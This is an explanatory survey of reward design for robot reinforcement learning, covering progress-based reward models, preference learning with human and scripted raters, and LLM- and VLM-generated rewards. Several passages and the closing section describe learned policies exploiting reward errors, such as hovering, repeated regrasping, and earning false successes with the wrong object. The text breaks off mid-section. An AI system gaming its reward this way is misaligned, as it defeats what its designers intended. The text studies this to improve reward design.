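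Rewarding only gains in progress removes the reason to hover, but the clumsy arm now earns reward twice for going from 0.3 to 0.6. A policy with time to spare can earn more by dropping the cup and regrasping it.

Rewarding each step with the signed change in progress fixes both problems. The drop subtracts 0.3 and the recovery adds it back, so the total reward depends only on the progress at the start and end of the attempt. With a discount factor below 1, the clean attempt also gets a higher total reward than the clumsy one.

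But hovering still earns nearly as much as finishing, so an arm learning to put things down needs a separate reward for the final outcome. Suppose an arm that fumbles the last movement ends with a progress of 0.2. Trying to place the cup is then worthwhile only if the chance of fumbling is below 12.5%. An extra reward of 1 for finishing raises that limit to about 61%.

### Adding step rewards to the final outcome

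In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to pay for progress without changing which policy is best. Their method, potential-based shaping, replaces the original reward $r_t$ with

$$r'_t = r_t + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Here $r_t$ might be 1 when the cup reaches the saucer and 0 otherwise. $\Phi$ is called the potential and can be any function of the state, such as a progress score. Over an attempt of $T$ steps, the intermediate terms cancel:

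$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r'_t = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t r_t + \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero once the attempt has ended, shaping adds only $-\Phi(s_0)$ to the return. This term depends only on where the arm started, so it shifts every policy's return by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. The guarantee holds even if the progress score is wrong. A bad score can slow learning, but it can't make hovering the best policy unless $r_t$ already does.

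The condition about the end of the attempt, which is easy to overlook, means that the last step must subtract whatever reward the arm has received for progress. The signed changes in the table leave out this subtraction, so hovering kept its 0.9. They effectively add a reward for final progress. That may be a sensible aim, but the guarantee doesn't cover it, and errors in the progress score then affect which policy is best.

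The cancellation works only if each state has a single potential, which the formula adds when the robot enters the state and subtracts when it leaves. A before-and-after model that judges each pair of images separately might score the drop at −0.30 and the recovery at +0.35. Each round of dropping and regrasping would then add 0.05, so the robot could again increase its reward by repeating the loop.

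Liang and colleagues combined step judgements and the outcome more simply for their main trial on a physical robot:

$$r_t = \hat p_t - 1 + s_t$$

where $\hat p_t$ is the predicted progress, and $s_t$ is 1 at the step where the task succeeds and 0 before. Each earlier step costs 1 minus the progress, so time spent close to the goal is cheap but never profitable. In the example, the clean attempt gets −49, hovering gets −55 and the clumsy attempt gets −66. The best attempt wins, but hovering beats finishing after a drop. The formula isn't potential-based shaping, so a policy that often fumbles could still learn from it to stop short.

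### Five levels for the end of an attempt

Real progress scores are far from perfect, and *RoboReward*, from January 2026, measures how far. Lee and colleagues first compared three kinds of reward on three simulated arm tasks. They trained a VLM to predict either success or failure, continuous progress, or progress in five levels, and then trained policies on its predictions. Both kinds of progress score worked nearly as well as the simulator's own success signal, while the learned success label did clearly worse. They chose five levels because people can apply them more consistently than a continuous scale:

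1. Nothing relevant to the goal has changed.
2. There is a small change towards the goal, but not enough.
3. There is good progress, but the result misses a major requirement or several requirements.
4. The result is right except for one minor requirement.
5. The result meets every requirement.

The levels describe only the final state, so they suit a reward given once, at the end.

Most large collections of robot recordings contain only successes, so they have no examples of a score like 2. Lee and colleagues made the missing examples from the successful recordings. They paired some videos with new instructions, so that a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a partial failure for "place pepper in the shelf" and a complete failure for "clean the pot on the stove". They also cut videos short while keeping the original instruction. GPT-5 mini described the videos and planned the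 new instructions, a smaller language model wrote them, and GPT-5 mini then rejected examples whose score didn't fit. The rest of the data came from RoboArena, whose human progress scores they converted to the five levels.

Adding these artificial failures to the training data reduced the average distance between the predicted and the correct level from 1.45 to 0.85. On the RoboArena recordings, which contain real failures, the models trained with and without the artificial ones did about equally well.

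For the test set of 2,831 episodes, one person checked each example and discarded it if the label seemed wrong. The person saw the proposed label and GPT-5 mini's reasons for it, which could have made them more likely to agree. Discarding disputed examples probably made the test easier than real use.

Of the 22 models, RoboReward 8B, which Lee and colleagues trained, had the lowest error at 0.67, followed by GPT-5 mini at 0.69 and GPT-5 at 0.81. The weakest model had an error of 1.61. GPT-5 mini may have had an advantage because it helped make and filter many of the labels. On the RoboArena recordings, GPT-5 mini's error was 0.86, slightly higher than that of Qwen3-VL 8B, an open model it beat easily overall. All the general-purpose models date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

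Each model's error also varies widely between robots and scenes, which the averages don't show. GPT-5's error was 0.28 on one set of recordings and 1.37 on another. RoboReward 8B's error was 1.39 on recordings of a two-armed robot handling towels, about twice its average.

Lee and colleagues also asked whether a more accurate reward model leads to a better policy. On the three simulated tasks, the correlation between accuracy and the policy's final performance was 0.83. This is encouraging, but most of the reward models were snapshots of one model at different stages of training, from untrained to fully trained. A strong correlation is easy to get across such a wide range, and it is weaker evidence that a small difference between two good models would matter.

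### Learning from failures that nobody scored

RoboReward has to manufacture a score for every failure. *ROBOMETER*, from March 2026, avoids most of this work by using comparisons. A recording of a dropped cup may have no sensible progress score, but it is clearly worse than a recording of a successful placement. Liang and colleagues train one VLM on three losses at once:

$$L = L_{\text{progress}} + L_{\text{preference}} + L_{\text{success}}$$

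The progress loss applies mainly to successful demonstrations and uses the fraction of time elapsed, $t/T$, as the label. For each frame, the network assigns probabilities to ten bins between 0 and 1, and the loss is lowest when the probability is concentrated in the bins nearest to $t/T$. The progress estimate is the average of the bin centres, weighted by probability. The success loss trains a separate output to predict whether the task is complete in each frame.

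For the preference loss, the network watches two attempts and predicts which one carries out the instruction better:

$$L_{\text{preference}} = -\log \hat P(\text{the better attempt})$$

The robot's reward comes from the progress estimate, not from this output. But all three outputs share one network, so learning to tell good attempts from bad ones also changes the progress estimates.

The comparisons come from more than a million recordings and are mostly automatic:

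- Software pairs a success with a failure at the same task, or a higher-scoring attempt with a lower-scoring one.
- It pairs attempts at two different tasks and shows the network only one of the instructions. The attempt at the other task loses and gets a progress of 0 throughout.
- It takes a successful video and plays part of it backwards, so that the robot seems to undo its work. The forward version wins.

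People contributed the demonstrations, some of the success labels and RoboArena's progress scores, but nobody watched these pairs to choose between them. This saves labelling work, but the model learns only the kinds of difference that the pairing rules produce. A gentle placement and a noisy one both count as successes, so no rule would rank the gentle one higher. The reversed videos are also an imperfect substitute for accidents, because a cup that glides backwards to the table looks very different from one that falls. Zhang and colleagues warn that artificial failures must be physically plausible, or they may introduce flaws that a policy can exploit.

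### What the metrics test

Liang and colleagues tested the model on several hundred attempts recorded at three institutions, in scenes that none of the models had trained on. They used two main measures. The first, value-order correlation or VOC, takes a successful attempt and correlates the predicted progress with elapsed time. A value of 1 means that the curve climbs in a straight line. The second is Kendall's $\tau$, which compares the final scores of failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task:

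$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} - \text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A value of 0 is no better than chance, and 0.64 means about 82% of pairs are in the right order if there are no ties.

A model that ignored the video and output only the fraction of time elapsed, $t/T$, would get a perfect VOC. Its curve would rise in a straight line for successes and failures alike, so even an attempt that dropped the cup would finish on 1.0. Because all the final scores would tie, its $\tau$ would be 0. A smoothly rising curve is therefore weak evidence that a model follows the task.

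Liang and colleagues saw this happen in an ablation, where they trained versions of the model with parts missing. With the progress loss but no comparisons, the model had a VOC of 0.93 and a $\tau$ of only 0.31. Adding comparisons raised $\tau$ to 0.54, and adding recordings of failures raised it to 0.64, while VOC barely changed. On one group of recordings, the progress-only version had a VOC of 0.91 and a $\tau$ of 0.08, so its rankings were close to random even though its curves rose almost perfectly.

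The full model's $\tau$ is 0.64 in the paper's tables but 0.66 in its discussion of the results. The lower figure is probably correct, because the more detailed tables give 0.643 and the main table in Liang and colleagues' July 2026 conference version also gives 0.64. The difference is too small to affect the comparison with other versions of the model.

In further ablations, removing the reversed videos lowered $\tau$ to 0.48, a larger drop than removing either of the other kinds of comparison. Replacing the preference loss with the Bradley-Terry formula, which scores each attempt separately, lowered $\tau$ to about 0.33. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the network no longer seeing both videos together. In a separate experiment on two simulated tasks, policies learned faster with the reward models that ranked attempts better.

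The same two measures separate the existing reward models:

| Model | VOC | Kendall's $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|
| VLAC | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| GVL | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| TOPReward | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Robo-Dopamine | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| ROBOMETER | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The comparison isn't entirely fair to the other models. Robo-Dopamine normally uses an image of the goal but wasn't given one here. RoboReward was trained to score finished attempts, but for VOC it had to score every frame. ROBOMETER had a $\tau$ of 0.55 when trained only on RoboReward's data, so different training data also explain part of the gap. On the benchmark of Lee and colleagues, that version had an average error of 0.75, which beat RoboReward 4B but not the larger RoboReward 8B.

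That benchmark's average error instead measures how far a model's scores are from the correct ones. A model that scored every attempt that deserved less than 5 one level too high would have a large error, even though it put most attempts in the right order. The average also hides the mistakes that do the most damage in training. If a model is exactly right on nine attempts and gives the tenth, a complete failure, 5 out of 5, its average error is only 0.4, but reinforcement learning will favour whatever the robot did in the tenth.

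Zhang and colleagues list further properties that need their own tests. One is whether the score depends on the instruction, which testers can check by pairing the same video with a different instruction. Another is whether the model signals low confidence when the video doesn't show enough to judge progress, for example because the gripper hides the cup. A model that always gives a confident score can be unsafe even if its average error is low. They also point out that a better policy doesn't prove that the progress score was faithful, since the policy also depends on how the robot explores and how people reset the scene.

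The rate of missed failures matters more than any of these averages for stopping a robot in time. On 100 attempts at seven tasks, ROBOMETER missed 23% of failures on average and wrongly flagged 30% of successes as failures, though it did better overall than the alternatives.

### Trials on physical robots

Lee and colleagues put their reward model to work on a small arm with two tasks, moving a toy monkey onto a towel and opening a drawer. The arm started from a policy that rarely succeeded and trained for 6,000 steps with one of three rewards at the end of each attempt. A person gave 1 for success and 0 for failure, while RoboReward 8B and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model for robotics, gave scores from 1 to 5. Each success rate comes from 20 trials:

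| Reward | Monkey onto towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

Training with RoboReward's rewards closed much of the gap to training with a person's, though with 20 trials per result the size of the remaining gap is uncertain. The person gave only a pass or fail, the crudest of the three rewards, but the arm learned more from correct pass-or-fail judgements than from detailed scores that were sometimes wrong, at least on short tasks like these.

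Some of Gemini's mistakes were basic. It gave 5 out of 5 when the drawer was still shut, and 2 out of 5 when the robot had opened it. It also gave full marks when the toy monkey was apparently still hanging above the towel. When Lee and colleagues asked it to describe that video, it said the robot had placed the monkey on the towel. This is the hovering problem again, but here neither rewarding the level of progress nor rewarding changes in it would help, because the model scores hovering as a finished task.

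Liang and colleagues ran a similar trial with a larger arm that had to take a bowl out of a tall dish rack and put it on a cluttered table. They started from $\pi_0$, a general-purpose VLA that succeeded 20% of the time, and left its weights unchanged while a smaller policy learned to steer it. After 10,000 steps, or about 40 minutes, the success rate was 85% with ROBOMETER's rewards and 55% with RoboReward's.

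They attribute the difference mainly to how RoboReward scored attempts with the wrong object. It often gave 5 out of 5 when the arm picked up something other than the bowl, which ended the attempt early and rewarded the mistake. In total, RoboReward reported 45 false successes and 6 true ones, while ROBOMETER reported 18 true successes and no false ones. The second kind of comparison, in which a correct action for the wrong task loses, trains the model to avoid this error.

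The set-up probably made RoboReward look worse than it would in its intended role. Liang and colleagues used the 4B version, which has a higher error than the 8B version on RoboReward's own benchmark, and they used its scores to decide during an attempt whether the robot had finished. Checking repeatedly gives a model more chances to report a false success than judging only the end. If a model checked an attempt 30 times and was wrong 3% of the time, independently at each check, it would report a false success in about 60% of failed attempts.

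False successes did even more harm in a task with two stages, putting a toy corn cob in a pot and then putting on the lid. The reward model's output determined when the robot could move on to the second stage. With ROBOMETER, the success rate rose from 20% to 70%. With RoboReward, it stayed at 20% because the model often classified corn that had landed near the pot as a success. The arm therefore learned to drop the corn in various parts of the dish rack.

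Liang and colleagues also tested whether step rewards help a robot learn from existing recordings, without making new attempts. They trained a low-cost arm on a mixture of good and failed demonstrations of two tasks, trying three discount factors for each kind of reward. ROBOMETER's rewards worked best with a factor of 0.9 and led to about 2.4 times the success rate of the best alternative. At that factor, a reward 50 steps away counts for about 0.5% of its value, so a single reward at the end would have little effect on what the robot learns about early steps. With a reward at every step, the robot can learn how good a grasp was from the rewards over the next second or two.

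## Reinforcement learning in simulation with a human-derived reward

A simulator produces experience much faster than anyone can judge it. If 4,096 simulated arms practise with the cup at once, each taking 50 steps a second, and one person answers a comparison every ten seconds, the arms take about two million steps between answers. A single arm would need more than eleven hours to take that many. For each answer, the person watches two clips, perhaps 100 steps in total. These figures are assumptions, but they aren't extreme, since Isaac Lab's drawer task ran nearly eight times as fast.

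The reward model has to supply the reward for every step that people don't label. If the simulator runs without pausing, the policy may start behaving in ways the labelled clips don't cover before the next answer arrives. Most methods therefore work in rounds. The robot practises for a fixed number of steps, training pauses while people answer a batch of questions, and practice resumes with a corrected reward.

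### A training run with PEBBLE

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, built a version of these rounds that later methods still extend and compare themselves with. They kept the comparisons and the Bradley-Terry loss of Christiano and colleagues, but changed what happens around them:

1. The robot explores for 10,000 steps before anyone answers a question.
2. The algorithm draws a large number of clip pairs and shows the rater those for which the reward model's prediction is closest to 50:50.
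3. It fits three reward networks to all the answers so far.
4. It goes back through the stored experience and replaces every old reward with the new model's prediction.
5. The policy practises and learns from the store until the next batch of questions is due.

The first stage is there because an untrained arm only twitches, and a rater who has to choose between two clips of twitching can't express much. During exploration, the robot earns a reward for reaching unfamiliar states:

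$$r^{\text{explore}}_t = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^{(k)} \rVert$$

where $s_t^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest state to $s_t$ among those the robot has already visited. A state 20 centimetres from that neighbour earns 2.3 more than one 2 centimetres away. The arm therefore spreads its attempts around the table, and the first clips are likely to show it touching the cup, knocking it or missing it in different ways.

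The fourth stage, relabelling, lets a few answers change the rewards for many stored steps. Suppose the store holds 3,000 steps in which the arm hovers over the saucer, and the first reward model gave each of them 0.4. After another batch of answers, the model gives them 0.1. Without relabelling, the policy would keep learning from the old 0.4. Christiano and colleagues had avoided this problem with learning algorithms that discard old experience, but those need far more practice. On a simulated four-legged robot, relabelling clearly improved the results, and the exploration stage improved them further.

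With 1,400 answers, PEBBLE trained policies for three simulated walking and running robots that did as well as policies the same learning algorithm trained on the true reward. The older method received up to 2,100 answers and still did worse than its own learning algorithm did with the true reward. PEBBLE also matched the true reward on six robot-arm tasks. All these answers came from a scripted rater, a program that picks whichever of two clips has the higher total true reward.

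In a few demonstrations, the researchers answered the questions themselves, spending no more than an hour on each. They taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 answers, whereas Christiano and colleagues had used 900. They also found that a two-legged walker could get the benchmark's maximum reward while using only one leg, and they taught it to use both with 200 answers.

The numbers of comparisons used for the arm tasks are less realistic. *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) follows PEBBLE's schedule of 50 comparisons for every 5,000 steps of practice. Each comparison shows two 50-step clips, so the rater sees 5,000 steps per batch, as many as the robot has taken since the last one. Over 500,000 steps this adds up to 5,000 comparisons. A program answers them almost instantly, but a person who took ten seconds over each would need nearly 14 hours.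 The 4,096 simulated arms could complete the same 500,000 steps in under three seconds.

### Starting with a rough reward

Not asking about obviously bad behaviour can reduce the number of questions. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, record 50,000 steps of random movement and give every step the lowest possible reward. The reward model first learns to reproduce those labels. The policy then practises briefly with the recordings in its replay buffer, so that the first clips the rater sees contain something other than random movement.

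They added this preparation to four comparison-based methods, including PEBBLE, and tested each on nine simulated tasks. It significantly improved learning speed or the final result in 23 of the 36 combinations and made none significantly worse. Recordings from a related task, such as opening a drawer when the target task was opening a door, worked about as well.

Some of the labels must be wrong, because a random movement occasionally brings the hand towards the cup. Muslimani and Taylor found that the resulting bias was small on their tasks, where random movement does earn close to the minimum reward. The assumption is riskier if doing very little is sometimes right. For example, an arm that pauses while a guest leans across the table may look much like an untrained arm.

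Cao and colleagues instead begin with a rough reward, which they call the prior, and use people's answers to correct it:

$$\hat r(s,a) = r^0(s,a) + r'\big(s,a,r^0(s,a)\big)$$

Here $r^0$ is the prior, which never changes, and $r'$ is a learned correction between −1 and 1. For the cup, the prior could be minus the distance between the cup and the saucer, which would give 0 to any cup on the saucer, however hard it landed. After raters had rejected enough clips in which the cup clattered, the correction might be −0.6 for a hard landing and close to 0 for a soft one.

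The prior can be a formula that an engineer writes in a minute, code from a language model, or a reward inferred from demonstrations. In tests of pressing a button and unlocking a door, the prior alone never exceeded a 60% success rate, while the sum of the prior and the correction reached 100%. Keeping the two parts separate also matters. When Cao and colleagues trained one network on demonstrations and then continued training it on comparisons, success on the button task stalled at 20%. They traced this to the change of loss function, after which the network almost stopped learning.

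A hand-written or language-model prior greatly reduces the number of answers PEBBLE needs. With 5 answers per batch instead of 50, or with answers requested a quarter as often, PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60% without a prior but stayed at 85% or more with one. Five answers per batch add up to 500, which take about 83 minutes at ten seconds each.

A bad prior does little harm if the answers are reliable. Cao and colleagues reversed the sign of the hand-written prior, so that it rewarded the arm for moving away from its goal, and the arm still learned to press the button every time. The correction network receives the prior's value as an input, so it can learn that lower values are better. On the door lock, however, learning with the reversed prior was slower than PEBBLE with no prior.

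### Scripted raters and their mistakes

Nearly all these results rest on scripted raters. Besides being fast, a scripted rater makes it possible to measure success exactly, because the researchers know which reward it is using. It is also far more consistent than a person. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, therefore gave scripted raters some human failings. Their rater prefers clip A to clip B with probability

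$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t} r_t^A - \sum_{t=1}^{H}\gamma^{H-t} r_t^B\Big]\Big)$$

where $H$ is the length of the clip and $\beta$ controls consistency. At $\beta = 0$ the rater guesses, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches a rater that always picks the higher total. If the totals differ by 0.8, a $\beta$ of 1 gives the better clip a probability of 0.69, and a $\beta$ of 5 gives it 0.98.

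Unlike the usual discount, the $\gamma$ in this formula reduces the weight of early steps. It represents a rater who mostly remembers how the clip ended. With $\gamma$ at 0.9 and a clip of 50 steps, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the weight and the first carries about 0.06%. Such a rater would hardly notice the arm brushing past a guest at the start of a clip that ends with a neat placement.

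| Scripted rater | What it does |
|---|---|
| Perfect | Always picks the clip with more true reward |
| Inconsistent | Picks by the formula above, with $\beta = 1$ |
| Mistaken | Picks correctly, then reverses the answer 10% of the time |
| Skipping | Gives no answer if both clips fall below a threshold |
| Tying | Calls the clips equal if their totals are close |
| Short-sighted | Weights the end of the clip, with $\gamma = 0.9$ |

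Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and an updated version of the older method with each rater on two walking tasks and two arm tasks. Both methods did fairly well with the perfect, skipping and tying raters, but often did badly with the inconsistent and mistaken ones. On the four-legged robot, the skipping and tying raters led to better policies than the perfect one. A plausible explanation is that a perfect rater picks a winner even when two clips are almost equally good, so the reward model learns a distinction that hardly matters. If so, an interface for human raters should let them declare a tie.

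If the rater skips every pair in which both clips are bad, the reward model never learns which is worse. For example, one clip may show the arm missing the cup while the other shows it pouring tea over somebody's hand. These experiments don't measure the effect of losing such comparisons.

In the same experiments, asking about pairs the reward model was unsure of worked better on the four-legged robot than asking at random, even though more of those pairs were ties. Asking more questions early or late in training made little difference compared with spreading them evenly.

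Cao and colleagues used two of these flawed raters to test whether a prior protects against bad answers. These are the success rates at pressing the button:

| Reward | Inconsistent rater | 10% mistakes | 15% mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 71.8% | 16.0% | 2.3% |
| With hand-written prior | 98.5% | 98.8% | 46.0% |
| With language-model prior | 94.9% | 91.3% | 48.7% |
| With prior from demonstrations | 86.6% | 46.5% | 28.8% |

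The first column's results come from PEBBLE and the other two columns' from a different comparison-based method with a longer training run, so the first can't be compared with the others. Within each column, the prior clearly helps. But even with the best priors, the success rate halves when mistaken labels rise from 10% to 15%, which leaves little room for careless rating. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), people rating clips of video games gave mistaken labels 5% to 10% of the time. The priors can handle that error rate, though clips of a robot arm may be harder to judge.

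### When people disagree with the true reward

All of B-Pref's raters judge by the same goal and differ only in how reliably their answers reflect it, whereas people may have a different goal. In their Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues found that human answers were often about as useful as 40% fewer scripted ones. They suggest human error, inconsistency between contractors and the uneven pace of labelling as causes. However, they scored the policies by the game's points, so a sensible human preference for something else would also have looked like an error.

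*Preference Transformer* (2023) compared human and scripted answers and found high rates of disagreement on every task, so results from scripted raters can mislead. The choice of rater can also change which method looks good. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), one competing method did much worse with scripted answers than with human ones, while two others performed about the same with both.

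Cao and colleagues saw the disagreement in a small study with five volunteers, who compared clips of a simulated arm whose task was to push open a window. The volunteers saw two clips side by side, with the true return of each printed above it, and chose one. They could declare a tie, but the instructions asked them to avoid this and to use the printed returns if they couldn't decide. In one comparison that the paper illustrates, and in others like it, most volunteers chose the clip with the lower return because the higher-scoring movement looked clumsy or indirect.

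Cao and colleagues do not report how often this happened across all the comparisons, so the size of the gap is unclear. The finding is more striking because the volunteers could see the simulator's printed return and still went against it. But showing the return also makes the study less like ordinary use, since someone teaching a robot at home would have no such number. On close pairs, volunteers may sometimes have just followed the return instead of making their own judgment.

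With 400 human answers, a policy that used a prior based on the distance between hand and window learned faster and succeeded more often than PEBBLE did without a prior. This is reasonable evidence that the method works with human answers. Success was measured by whether the window opened, so the result doesn't show whether the volunteers liked the final movement.

Muslimani and Taylor ran a larger study in which 16 people trained two simple simulated systems, a swinging pendulum and a pole on a cart. With budgets of 40 and 48 comparisons, the method with preparation on random movement performed significantly better than PEBBLE on both systems. Each trial took 60 to 90 minutes. If that covered both methods, as the description implies, each comparison took roughly 40 to 70 seconds including instructions and waiting, so the ten seconds assumed above may be too low for a whole session. Twelve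 of the 16 participants had a background in AI or machine learning, which weakens the claim that the method suits non-experts.

Studies like these are unusual. Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 papers on learning from preferences published between 2012 and 2024. Fewer than half tested their method on people other than the authors, and only 41% of those, at most about nine papers, included non-experts. Scripted raters remain common. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) addresses part of the problem by giving each scripted user different priorities. It then adds B-Pref-style noise that changes 16% or 28% of the labels. But the priorities are weights on qualities that the researchers chose, so the labels can't reflect objections to anything else.

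Even a test on a physical robot may involve no human judgement. Cao and colleagues trained policies in simulation for a Franka Panda arm, using labels computed from the true reward, and ran them on the real arm without further training. Each figure averages 100 attempts:

| Task | Practice steps | PEBBLE | With prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a cube | 150,000 | 95% | 100% |
| Push a cube to a goal | 600,000 | 50% | 70% |
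| Push a cube to a goal | 800,000 | 90% | 95% |
| Pick up a cube and carry it to a goal | 600,000 | 0% | 85% |
| Pick up a cube and carry it to a goal | 800,000 | 0% | 95% |

The prior made the greatest difference on the hardest task, and PEBBLE nearly caught up on the others. A push or a carry counted as a success if the cube ended within 5 centimetres of the goal, so the test didn't measure how the arm moved. The training schedule was 50 labels every 5,000 steps. If training kept to this schedule throughout, the 800,000-step policies used 8,000 labels, or about 22 hours of answers at ten seconds each.

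### Reward code from a language model

A simulator can compute many useful rewards at every step without human feedback, because it has the privileged state. In the button task, the true reward gives up to 2 points for bringing the gripper to the button and, once the gripper is within 5 centimetres, up to 8 more for pushing the button in. For a door, the simulator can read the angle of the hinge. For the cup, the simulator could check at each step whether the fingers are touching the handle, whether the cup is upright and how hard the cup has just hit something.

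Somebody still has to decide which of these quantities matter and how to combine them, and a language model can make a first attempt. In Eureka, which Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues published in 2024, the model writes reward code, a policy trains on it in simulation, and the model revises the code based on the results. A person can take part by watching the trained policy and describing what is wrong with it. DrEureka extends the approach to physical robots.

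Cao and colleagues used a simpler version to produce their language-model priors. They gave GPT-5 a one-line description of the task and the simulator's source code, asked it for a reward, and kept the best-running of five candidates without any revision. For the two-legged walker, GPT-5 wrote

$$r^0 = e^{-\frac{(v-1)^2}{2(0.25)^2}} + 0.5\cdot\frac{1+z}{2} + 0.5\, e^{-\frac{(h-1.2)^2}{2(0.2)^2}}$$

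where $v$ is the forward speed in metres per second, $z$ is 1 when the torso is upright, and $h$ is its height in metres. These are the right three quantities, and the benchmark's own reward uses the same ones. The benchmark, however, multiplies posture by speed, while GPT-5 added them. The table shows the share of the maximum reward that a perfectly upright walker gets at different speeds:

| Forward speed | GPT-5's reward | Benchmark's reward |
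|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 50% | 17% |
| 0.25 m/s | 51% | 38% |
| 0.5 m/s | 57% | 58% |
| 1 m/s | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 m/s | 57% | 100% |

Under GPT-5's reward, a walker that stands still collects half the maximum, and taking a first slow step adds almost nothing to that while risking a fall. The code also penalises walking faster than 1 metre a second, which the benchmark doesn't. Each line looks sensible on its own, and the fault appears only when a policy trains on the reward. Cao and colleagues found that learning with this reward as a prior was slower than with their hand-written prior, which only rewarded staying upright. On the arm tasks, the language-model priors were the best of the three kinds.

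A person's comment could correct this kind of error. Someone who watched the trained walker for a few seconds could report that it just stands there, and a language model could respond by multiplying the terms. One remark per training run is much less work than thousands of comparisons, and an engineer can read and check the resulting formula, unlike the contents of a learned reward network.

Reward code is limited to quantities the program can read. Cao and colleagues tested this limitation with policies that worked from camera images. Neither the policy nor the prior received the object's current position, so GPT-5's code had to rely on the hand's position and the object's starting position. Policies trained on such code alone succeeded almost 0% of the time, because they learned to move through the right part of the table without finishing the task. Adding a correction learned from comparisons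 let the policies solve both tasks tested. The comparisons came from a scripted rater that still had the exact positions, so its labels supplied the missing information.

### Replacing the rater with a model

Language models and VLMs can also make the comparisons themselves. RL-VLM-F, an earlier method, shows a VLM the final image from each of two attempts and prompts it to analyze how well each achieves the goal. A second prompt is then used to convert the analysis into a preference or "no difference". The rest of the training loop stays the same. A model can label many comparisons at any hour, which narrows the gap between simulation speed and labelling speed.

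A final image doesn't show how the gripper got there, so *VARP* (Singh, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) draws the gripper's path over the image, shading the line from bright yellow at the start to darker at the end. The paper reports that this improves the VLM's accuracy by about 15% to 20% on simulated arm tasks. With the full method, policies succeeded about 70% to 80% of the time, compared with less than 50% for standard approaches. The VLM was GPT-4o, which is now old, so drawing the path may help current models less.

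The line shows where the cup went but gives little idea of how fast or how hard it landed. If the saucer doesn't break, slamming the cup down can produce almost the same picture and overlaid line as placing it gently.

The accuracy figures measure how often the VLM agrees with the simulator's reward, because Singh and colleagues took the correct answers from it. A VLM that agreed with that reward perfectly would have disagreed with most of Cao's volunteers on the clumsy-looking clips. A higher score therefore means that the VLM is a better substitute for a scripted rater, which is already available in simulation, but the figures don't test whether it is a better substitute for a person.

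Singh and colleagues add a second term to the reward model's loss:

$$L = L_{\text{preference}} - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_t \hat r(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

They intend it to keep the reward in line with what the current policy can do, and they report that it raises returns by 20% to 30% on walking and running tasks. As written, though, the loss falls whenever the reward model scores the policy's own attempts higher, whether or not they are good. Adding a constant to the reward at every step would also lower the loss, and comparisons between equally long clips can't reveal such a constant. The preference term limits these effects only where there are labels, so a large $\lambda$ could train the reward model to give high rewards to whatever the robot already does.

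Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *PRIMT*, combine two kinds of model because they fail in different ways. A language model that reads an attempt as a list of positions and actions can follow the order of events, but may invent contacts that never happened. A VLM that looks at selected frames can usually see whether the cup is on the saucer, but misses how the motion unfolded. PRIMT asks each model several times, changing the order of the two attempts, and takes a majority vote. Its confidence in the result is

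$$C = \alpha\,\bar C + (1-\alpha)\,\dot C$$

where $\bar C$ is the average confidence stated in the answers that agree with the majority, $\dot C$ is the majority's share of the votes, and $\alpha$ is typically 0.5. If four out of five answers favour attempt A with an average confidence of 0.9, the result is 0.85. When the two models disagree, the method favours the VLM if the attempts look very different and the language model if one motion is much jerkier than the other. If both have low confidence, it records no preference.

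Repeating a question exposes answers that depend on chance or on which attempt came first, but not a mistake that the model makes every time. Five identical wrong answers, each with a stated confidence of 0.95, would together get a confidence of 0.975.

With *PRIMT*, Wang and colleagues report better results than both scripted raters and earlier model-based raters across eight simulated tasks, and they also tried the method on a physical arm. *PrefCLM* (2024), which pools the answers of several language models, reports results that equal or beat those from scripted raters tuned by experts. It seems odd that a model could beat a scripted rater, which has access to the true reward. PRIMT may do better partly because it also uses language models to generate example attempts for the robot to start from and edited versions that show which step mattered, so the comparison doesn't measure label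 quality alone.

The physical-robot trial in *RoboReward* is still the clearest comparison with a person. A human's pass-or-fail verdicts trained the arm better than either VLM's scores did. The result doesn't apply exactly to preferences, because the VLMs gave scores, but it is a reason to keep some human feedback.

A practical approach would be to have models answer most of the comparisons and people answer the ones the models can't decide, which VARP currently throws away. If a model left 8% of 5,000 comparisons undecided, people would have 400 to answer, the same number that Cao's volunteers answered. People would also need to check a random sample of the model's confident answers, since any consistent mistake would be among those.

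## How policies exploit errors in the reward

A policy can earn a high reward by doing the task well or by reaching a situation that the reward scores too highly. Researchers call the second case reward exploitation, or reward hacking. The arms that hovered over the saucer or kept regrasping the cup exploited badly designed formulas, which an engineer could read. The errors in a learned reward model are harder to find by inspection, but training tends to lead the policy to them. Google DeepMind (2020) attributes such behaviour to a misspecified task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. A better algorithm may make the behaviour worse by finding the error sooner.

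### Why training finds errors that testing misses

Suppose early attempts with the cup end in one of three ways, and the reward model is wrong about only one of them:

| How the attempt ends | Share of early attempts | Correct score | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup in the middle of the saucer | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| Cup misses the saucer | 79.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Cup balanced on the saucer's rim | 0.2% | 0 | 1.5 |

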